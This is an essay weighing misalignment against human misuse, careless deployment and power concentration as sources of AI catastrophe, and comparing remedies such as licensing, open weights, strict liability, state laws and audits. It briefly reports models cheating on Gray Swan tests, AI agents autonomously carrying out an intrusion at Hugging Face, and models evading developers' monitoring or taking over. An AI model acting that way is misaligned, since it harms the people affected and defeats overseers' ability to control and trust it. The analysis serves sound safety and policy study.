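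The most persuasive part of the article is about organisations that tried to protect themselves from the profit motive. DeepMind's founders worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away from it in 2017. Google raised their pay, and they stayed. OpenAI gave its non-profit board a duty to humanity rather than to investors, but when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI's staff helped to get him back within a week. Lovely says the board seems to have acted out of distrust of Altman, not over an immediate safety problem. The episode is therefore good evidence that investors can defeat a board, but weaker evidence about what they would do in a safety emergency.

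All this explains why companies take the risk better than it explains why the risk exists. Lovely titles this part of his article "Capitalism Makes It Worse", a more modest claim than calling capitalism the root cause. He also quotes a 2023 warning by leading researchers that "no one currently knows how to reliably align AI behavior with complex values". If they are right, a charity wouldn't know how either, although it might be willing to wait until it did.

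Profit isn't the only motive either. Lovely's article opens with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly calls efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "sentimental nonsense", and the AI pioneer Richard Sutton, who says that "we should not resist succession" by machines. Sutton's reasons are more philosophical than financial. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it still let anthrax escape from a secret weapons plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and had the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

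Someone who agrees with Lovely could reply that a government usually has more reason than a company to take the public's losses into account, because it has to govern the people who suffer them. That seems right, and it makes profit a good explanation of why today's race is so fast. But it doesn't show that developers could trust their systems if the race ended.

### Shares of blame can add up to more than 100%

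Blaming greedy companies more for a danger does not require blaming misaligned machines less. People often argue as if the causes had to divide a fixed amount of blame, and an example with invented figures shows why this is a mistake.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers deploy a powerful AI system carelessly, and the system has a technical fault that can lead it to pursue an unintended aim. Catastrophe follows in 10% of careless cases and 2% of careful ones. The total risk is then (50% × 10%) + (50% × 2%) = 5% + 1% = 6%.

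| What changes | Risk from careless deployment | Risk from careful deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Nobody is careless | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Every developer fixes the fault | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only careful developers fix the fault | 5% | 0% | 5% |

Ending carelessness removes two-thirds of the risk, and ending the technical fault removes all of it. These shares add up to 167% because four of the six percentage points of risk depend on both carelessness and the fault. Removing either one eliminates those four points, so they count towards both shares.

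One example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disease in which a substance in ordinary food damages the brain. The damage requires both the gene and the diet, so one could call it entirely genetic or entirely dietary. Doctors treat it through diet because a child's diet is much easier to change than their genes, but that doesn't imply that the gene is less to blame.

Averaging over the order in which the two causes are removed makes the shares add up. If people end carelessness first, that removes four points, and the technical fix removes the remaining two. If they fix the fault first, that removes all six, and ending carelessness removes nothing more. The average gives carelessness a third of the blame and the fault two-thirds. Economists sometimes divide costs this way, but it is a rule for dividing a total and doesn't reveal anything new about the causes.

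The last row of the table should worry anyone who hopes for a purely technical solution. If a fix for misalignment is expensive or slows a product down, the developers who most need it may leave it out. In that case, even a perfect fix would remove only one of the six points.

The root-cause version depends most on the 2% risk that remains when developers are careful. If the remaining risk were 0.1%, the total would be 5.05%, and ending carelessness would remove 98% of it, so the root-cause version would be almost entirely true. If the remaining risk were 8%, the total would be 9%, and ending carelessness would remove only a ninth of it.

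Nobody knows the real figure. The wide gap between models in Gray Swan's cheating tests suggests that a developer's choices may matter a great deal, but even the best model sometimes cheated. Its developer was also racing competitors, so we can't tell from this result what a company with no rivals and plenty of time could achieve. The tests also measured cheating on ordinary tasks, which may be much easier to train away than whatever would cause a catastrophe.

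### When obedience serves the wrong person

*Misalignment or misuse?*, by the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, argues that fixing the fault might have a serious drawback that the table doesn't show, because a system that obeys its operator better also serves a bad operator better. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. Anyone who thinks that such a system could overpower humanity for its own purposes should also accept that it could do so on somebody's orders. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps departing from instructions, so misuse on this scale seems to require substantial alignment.

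A formula shows when this outweighs the benefit. Let *a* be the probability that alignment works, *m* the risk of catastrophe if it fails, and *u* the risk of catastrophe through misuse if it works. The total risk is (1 − *a*)*m* + *au*. Raising *a* by one percentage point changes the total by (*u* − *m*)/100, so it lowers the total only if *u* is smaller than *m*. In the table, *m* is 20%, another invented figure.

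| Chance that alignment works | Total risk if misuse risk is 5% | Total risk if misuse risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 29% |
| 100% | 5% | 30% |

In the middle row of the 5% column, misalignment accounts for 2 percentage points of the total (10% × 20%) and misuse for 4.5 (90% × 5%). Misuse is more than twice as large a danger, but better alignment would still lower the total, because the ranking takes into account how likely alignment is to work, while the formula's condition compares *u* with *m* directly. So someone who correctly ranks misuse first can't conclude from that alone that alignment work is a waste of money.

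The answer also depends on what one is trying to prevent. Suppose *m* is 20% and *u* is 25%, but half of the misalignment catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with a twentieth of the misuse ones. The chance of extinction would then be 10% from misalignment and 1.25% from misuse. Better alignment would make a catastrophe more likely but extinction less likely, so two people who agreed on every number could still disagree about whether to pursue it.

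The formula treats alignment as all or nothing, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stress that it comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might pose both risks, if it were obedient enough to help a terrorist with one terrible act but unreliable enough to turn on everybody later. It might also be safer than a fully aligned or fully misaligned system, if it were too well behaved to seize power but too inflexible to be much use to a tyrant. Much depends on whether a system adapts as its operator's wishes change. One that kept to the goals a ruler had when it was trained would be poorly suited to a plan lasting years, and might also end up misaligned.

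The answer also depends on whom the system is aligned with. The philosopher Simon Friederich has argued that a completely aligned AGI would, by definition, try to do whatever its operators wanted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that developers could in principle align it with everyone whose interests count morally, which would leave nobody outside the group for it to harm. They therefore think the conflict between alignment and safety from misuse is practical rather than logical.

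The main methods for training a model to behave as its developer intends work for anyone, whatever their intentions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely, whatever that is. Constitutional AI replaces most of the human raters with a model that applies written principles. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". A developer can also use these methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways round the refusals, and anyone who has the model's weights can remove them cheaply with a little more training.

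A very capable AI agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse might be able to protect itself. But its owners could then have trouble correcting it, and people who fear misalignment want to avoid AI systems that can defy their owners. Many safety researchers try to build "corrigible" systems, whose goals people can change, but a thief or a dictator could change those goals too.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their conclusion is speculative, since they looked at only a few techniques and AGI might not resemble today's models. They don't recommend giving up on alignment, but their argument does count against any supporter of the machine-agency account who thinks that solving alignment would make AI safe. The total risk in the formula can't fall below the smaller of *m* and *u*, however well alignment works.

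### A catastrophe that nobody planned

In every case so far, somebody misuses a system, deploys it carelessly, or fails to control its goals. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) describe a route to catastrophe that requires none of these. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the world even if each AI system did its job.

They begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems can't run without people. Wages and other payments for labour have been about 60% of American national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. An economy that neglected people would run short of workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers,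 and even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it.

AI that did most jobs better and more cheaply would remove this dependence. It would also weaken deliberate steering, because strikers would lose their leverage and people without wages would have little influence as consumers. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because companies that insist on having a person check every decision lose business to those that don't, and governments that insist on it fall behind their rivals.

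Some obvious remedies would shift the problem without solving it. If a government taxed the profits from AI and paid every citizen an income, citizens would depend on the government for money, but it would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is a reason for concern, but the pattern has exceptions. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because it was already one when it discovered oil.

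In the milder version of the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable, and may even grow richer, but decide less and less. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

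Both accounts fit parts of this story, but neither fits it well. The human-agency account fits in that people decide to hand over the work, but no villain is in charge and no single person could prevent the outcome by behaving better. Machines end up running nearly everything, as in the machine-agency account, though none of them has to seek power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a scheme for classifying risks, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, and gives the responsible entity simply as "variable".

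This is difficult partly because "losing control" can mean several things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three kinds of disempowerment that Adam Bales distinguished. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Most stories about rogue AI involve domination, but gradual disempowerment can produce the other two without it.

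A single AI system could also bring about much the same result without competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent with the correctly specified goal of human welfare could still have reason to leave people with formal authority that has no real effect. If people were nominally in charge but unable to change anything, they couldn't tell from that alone whether a market or an AI system had caused it.

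The case for gradual disempowerment explains how people would lose their leverage much better than it explains why they could never get it back. When the process begins, people still have votes, property and armies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies which profit from replacing people will spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, so that people lose influence over politics and culture as their wages fall. This is plausible, and the tobacco industry did something similar for decades. But campaigners and governments eventually restricted tobacco, and nobody has measured whether the pressure to replace people would be stronger than the resistance to it.

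*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Gradual disempowerment does seem to need that progress, because if AI stopped improving while companies still needed workers in most jobs, workers would keep most of their bargaining power. The objection is less reassuring without clearer signs that progress is stopping.

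### Many small harms and one shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, starts from the harms that scholars of AI ethics already study. In the usual story of AI catastrophe, which the paper calls *decisive*, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes the catastrophe. In the *accumulative* story, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

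Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks for attacking power grids. Governments watch everyone, and few people trust them. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

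Weakening a society can greatly raise its risk of collapse even if shocks become no more frequent. Suppose a serious shock arrives once every ten years, and a healthy society has a 99% chance of surviving each one, while a weakened society has a 70% chance. Over fifty years, the healthy society has about a 5% chance of collapsing (1 − 0.99⁵), and the weakened one about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). An investigator who looked only at the last cyberattack before a collapse would miss the earlier weakening, which accounts for this difference.

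This also makes it hard to say who caused the collapse. The final attack might come from a criminal, a state, or a misaligned system, and it could matter less than the weakness that made it fatal. Thousands of people and companies would have contributed to that weakness, mostly through acts that looked minor at the time.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region becomes a global one. This is a good argument that a collapse could spread widely, but a less convincing one that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, the scenario gives reasons to raise the probability of a catastrophe, but much less evidence about the chance of recovering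 from one. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

The accumulative story undermines a division that both sides of the public debate often assume. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he didn't regard as "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms Gebru studies could be early stages of the kind of disaster Hinton fears. This wouldn't settle whether a superintelligence is coming. The decisive and accumulative stories could both be true, and a weakened society would presumably also be worse at containing a rogue system.

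### The argument from human frailty

Someone might accept all this and still say that people are the weak point every time, so it makes sense to work on people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the argument from human frailty, where frailty means the ordinary limits of people and organisations, such as ignorance, bias, carelessness and greed. They reconstruct the argument roughly as follows.

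1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People already have good reasons to reduce those frailties.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.

They doubt that the first premise is the whole truth. Several research groups might each do careful, sensible work, and their combined results might still be dangerous. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate, or combining results without enough thought, is a frailty too. But if every possible cause counts as frailty, the premise becomes true of any harm from any technology and is no longer useful as advice. Gradual disempowerment raises the same difficulty. A company that automates because its rivals have done so is making a reasonable decision, and calling this "collective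 frailty" doesn't help anyone decide what to do about it.

The last step is the weakest. Swoboda and colleagues point out that people might have to study takeover scenarios to find out which frailties matter. In the example of careless deployment, "be more careful" gives little guidance to a developer who doesn't know how a dangerous system would behave in testing. House fires need oxygen, but people still buy fireproof materials. Similarly, good reasons to work on frailty don't imply that nobody should work on anything else.

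It may also be impossible to correct the relevant human frailties well enough. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading experts, assess the danger so differently that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. Their disagreement is a fair reason to doubt that people will recognise a threat in time, but equally a reason to doubt those who warn of one.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument contains an important truth, because people could reduce many serious AI risks by dealing with familiar human failings. They reject only the inference that little else is needed. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not a disinterested assessment. But its main objection doesn't depend on any estimate of the danger from AI. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely still needs a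 better reason to ignore it than the fact that people would have helped cause it.

### Which versions allow for serious misalignment risk

Three of the four versions of the human-agency account can be true even if misalignment poses a serious risk. The responsibility version is consistent with a risk of any size, because it concerns who is responsible for a disaster rather than how likely one is.

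The ranking version is consistent with the misalignment account because the smaller danger can still be very large. In the example where alignment has a 90% chance of working and misuse risk is 5%, misalignment ranks second but still has a 2% chance of causing catastrophe, which is more than any regulator would accept from a power station.

The root-cause version can be true only if misalignment is real. It implies that little of the risk would remain if developers were careful and unhurried, but the risk could still be serious while they are careless and rushed.

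The two accounts can both be true unless the rival one includes the claim that misalignment isn't a real danger. That claim contradicts the view that misalignment is a serious risk, however people divide the blame or change the incentives. Someone who says only that today's AI systems are too weak to do great harm can avoid the contradiction, but only by allowing that later systems might be strong enough.

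## How to choose remedies when both risks count

Someone worried about both misaligned systems and powerful people can't simply combine the two lists of remedies, because some remedies for one danger make the other worse. The table gives a best guess at how each main proposal would change each risk. Nobody has measured these effects, and few of the proposals have had a full trial.

| Remedy | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
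|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Lower | Lower or higher, depending on the owner | Possibly higher |
| Restricting advanced AI to a few supervised developers | Probably lower | Lower while the models stay secret | Higher |
| Releasing model weights openly | Probably higher | Higher, though defenders gain too | Lower |
| Liability for developers and operators | Lower | Somewhat lower | Little change |
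| Outside audits and incident reporting | Lower | Somewhat lower | Little change, unless auditors examine who controls the developer |
| Limits on state surveillance and military use | Slightly lower | Lower where the state is the culprit | Lower |
| A pause or ban | Lower while it holds | Little change, since existing systems stay in use | Depends on who is exempt |

Alignment research has mixed effects because a more obedient system also serves a bad owner better. But methods for finding hidden aims inside a model would help against both dangers, since an aim that arose by accident in training would look much the same to a tester as a loyalty that an executive planted on purpose. Somebody unsure which danger is larger might therefore fund these methods before work that only makes models easier to steer. The testers would have to come from outside the company, because an executive who had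 planted a loyalty would be unlikely to publish the result.

### A few guarded developers or many open ones

The sharpest conflict is over how many people should have the most capable AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the term "nonproliferation" from nuclear weapons policy to describe measures that keep it to a few people. These include requiring a licence to build powerful models, controlling chip exports, and banning the publication of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or alter it.

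People who fear misalignment have good reasons to like these measures. Five laboratories can agree to slow down far more easily than five hundred, and a government can post inspectors in each. If a model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, a company that runs it on its own computers can switch it off, whereas nobody can recall a file that people have downloaded a million times.

But those five laboratories would then have exclusive access to the strongest AI, which makes a coup easier, and the government that issued their licences would have power over all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that when thousands of products run on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They add that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their own researchers get the deep access that safety research needs.

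When a model is released openly, university researchers can study its inner workings, small countries don't depend on a supplier who might cut them off, and no ruler holds the only copy, but terrorists can get a copy too. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension "inescapable".

The safest number of developers depends heavily on how hard alignment is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a lone developer has a 20% chance of using its lead to seize power, and that this chance falls to 4% with five developers and 1% with twenty. Suppose also that each developer has some chance of losing control of a system, with catastrophic results, and that all these chances are independent.

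| Number of developers | Total risk if each has a 1% chance of losing control | Total risk if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 19.0% | 3.0% |

If the chance of losing control is 1%, five developers are much safer than one or twenty, but if it is 0.1%, twenty are safest. Two people could therefore agree about the danger of tyrants and still disagree about licensing because one of them thinks alignment is harder. The example also understates the risk of having many developers, because it ignores the extra pressure to hurry that comes with more rivals and the criminals who would get hold of AI if everybody could.

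### Resilience, and attacks that outrun it

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would fail even at its own goal of limiting who has capable models, because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open models, then online access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish.

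The American government once put similar restrictions on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later government decisions undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

They understate the bottleneck somewhat. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and the data centres that house the chips are hard to hide. Controlling chips can delay a rival, but it can't stop a model from spreading once somebody has published or stolen its weights.

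Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders, companies can pay outsiders to report software flaws, and hospitals, schools and power grids can use AI to find their own weak points. Fixing a flaw makes a hospital safer from criminals, foreign armies and misaligned agents. Resilience also doesn't depend on a single barrier, whereas nonproliferation could collapse if someone finds a much cheaper way to train a model.

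The main objection is that some attacks outpace any defence. Slaughter and May's *It's the end of the world as we know It* retells Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, there would be about 8,000 bombers, and cities could not be rebuilt fast enough. People would have to keep the recipe secret or watch everybody.

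AI hasn't produced a recipe like that, but biology comes closer to it than software does. Scientists developed the first COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, a record, but the virus had already killed more than a million people. Even with software, where a company may write a fix in days, somebody has to install it on every machine, and an attacker needs only one they missed.

Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, but they accept that attackers can use it without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. They recall a time when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they concede that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

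The remaining dispute is mostly about how long defenders need. If the best models stay private for six months and hospitals can fix their systems in that time, a short delay followed by wide release makes sense. If hospitals need five years because they can't afford to replace old equipment sooner, a six-month delay won't protect them.

Resilience is also harder to organise, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit. It needs legislators, agencies and many other bodies to act, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies without any of them. The American government is not known for coordinating so many bodies well.

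### Paying without proof of fault

American courts usually make a company pay for an accident only if it was negligent. For a few "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, the company pays however careful it was, because a serious risk remains even when everyone takes care. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category. Porcaro relies on the developers' own statements that their models keep getting better at hacking and that the models' safeguards are bound to be imperfect.

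Strict liability would change what even a careful company does. Suppose a hacking test is worth $2 million to a developer but, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 1% chance of doing $500 million of damage to others. The expected damage is $5 million. The developer would run the test under a negligence rule, because other people would bear that cost, but under strict liability it would have to pay for any damage itself, so it would cancel the test or find a safer way to run it. Juries also wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months.

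Both sides of the debate could support holding companies liable, since the company pays whether a misaligned model or a careless manager caused the harm. Porcaro suggests that the law might hold the company hosting a model and the customer using it jointly liable. A victim could then collect the full sum from either, even if each blamed the other. This would work less well for open models, because a criminal can run one at home without a hosting company and may have no money to pay.

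Courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and damaged property, not stolen data, so Porcaro doesn't expect an easy win. The proposal also doesn't claim to settle existential risk. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Lawsuits wouldn't deter a ruler who controlled the courts. Strict liability might also concentrate the industry further, if only the largest developers could afford the insurance.

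### What three states require

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on catastrophic AI risk, so the main American rules come from California, New York and Illinois. Developers can't easily avoid these three states, which lawmakers estimate make up roughly 40% of the country's AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
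| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's law is a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July.

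The laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, though Illinois doesn't require one until 2028. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers.

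All three laws share the definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following.

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This clause addresses misuse.
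- Without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This could be misalignment, or misuse by somebody who set the model loose.
- It evades the control of its developer or user. This clause addresses misalignment.

The definition omits power concentration. A leader's coup using obedient machines would probably fit none of these clauses, because the leader would be supervising the machines. Gradual disempowerment also falls outside the definition, because it involves no single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government too, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. States have little power over the federal government in any case, so limits on the Pentagon would have to come from Congress.

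The reporting rules might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's agents met that description. The published frameworks may matter more, because they must cover internal use, including models that circumvent oversight, and the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

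A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also criticizes California's enforcement for depending on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York's attorney general has announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

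Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditors check whether companies follow their own standards. A developer that promises little can therefore pass easily. Audits should work better against broken promises, such as when a company pledges to act on alerts and then lets staff carry on despite them.

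### Who controls a safe developer

If a developer passes every audit and its systems do exactly what it intends, their effect on the world depends on who decides what the developer intends. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows how small that group can be.

Anthropic's filing created five classes of common stock and offered the public only one, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live* that seven people own one special share through a company called Founder LLC, which gives them 50.1% of the voting power, so nobody can outvote them. The public shares were trading by November 20, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

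Anthropic's seven founders elect only three directors. An independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the majority of the board and can remove them. The trust's members, who include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, choose their own replacements. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, also reports that, for one designated seat, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice and let employees vote on it. Anthropic's status as a public benefit company also protects directors from investor lawsuits when they put safety ahead of profit.

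*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns but also concentrates authority in a small group. Supporters of the root-cause version should welcome the protection, since investors helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023. People who worry most about concentrated power will notice that seven founders and four trustees hold nearly all the formal control, and that the public can't vote any of them out.

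Spreading the votes among ordinary shareholders wouldn't remove this conflict, because shareholders generally want returns. It also wouldn't determine who inside the company can alter a model's training, which is where somebody would plant a hidden loyalty. Requiring several people to approve such changes and outsiders to test the result would address that danger more directly.

New York's law shows how easily a regulator can miss this kind of control. The bill to amend it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), was introduced in January 2026. That version required privately held developers to name everyone with an interest of at least 5%. The threshold for publicly traded developers was 50%. If "interest" means a financial stake, Anthropic may have nobody to name, even though seven people can outvote everyone else.

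### Limits on governments, and a pause

Limits on state surveillance and military use of AI are the most direct remedy for a government concentrating power. They also help a little with misalignment, since a system that controls no weapons does less damage if it goes wrong. Their main weakness is that a rival state may not accept them, and officials already cite China as a reason to give the American military more AI. That objection is much weaker against rules about how a government treats its own citizens, because a country loses little to a foreign rival by requiring a warrant before the police can use a model to search everyone's messages.

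A pause or ban on developing more capable AI would give alignment researchers time and remove the reason to rush, as long as everyone complied. People can support one without expecting machines to escape human control. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to giving "ruthless private companies" such power over the future, whether or not AI will cause our extinction.

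A pause in AI development would do nothing about the surveillance that existing models already make cheap, and it might keep today's leading companies ahead. Enforcing it worldwide would mean inspecting data centres in countries that don't trust each other. Exempting armies would be even worse from the human-agency point of view, because governments would go on building stronger systems while everyone else had stopped.

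### Measures that both accounts can support

Narayanan and Kapoor separate policies that would help whichever view of AI is right from those whose value depends on which view is right. The first group includes research on risks, transparency rules, incident reporting, early warning systems, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. Strict liability, independent tests for hidden aims, and warrants for AI surveillance seem to belong there too. The second group includes open model releases and having several competing regulators, which would help against concentrated power but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

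A letter to Congress shows that agreement on the first group is possible. In Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), groups such as Common Cause, Consumer Action and the Black Voters Matter Fund joined the Future of Life Institute in asking for an investigation and legally binding safeguards. They say an AI system planned and carried out the intrusion autonomously, and they also trace the incident to OpenAI's decisions. But agreement hasn't yet been enough. Kapoor and Narayanan observed in their later essay that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers, which both camps support.

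Decisions about open release, licensing, a pause and how much of a budget goes to alignment depend much more on how one ranks the risks. Someone who can't settle the ranking could prefer reversible choices. Publishing a model's weights is permanent. A legislature can legally repeal a licensing law, but the licensed companies would lobby to keep it, and a leader with sole control of advanced AI might not allow a repeal. Holding back each new model's weights for a few months while defenders prepare, and giving any licensing law an expiry date, would be less risky than committing fully to open release or licensing.
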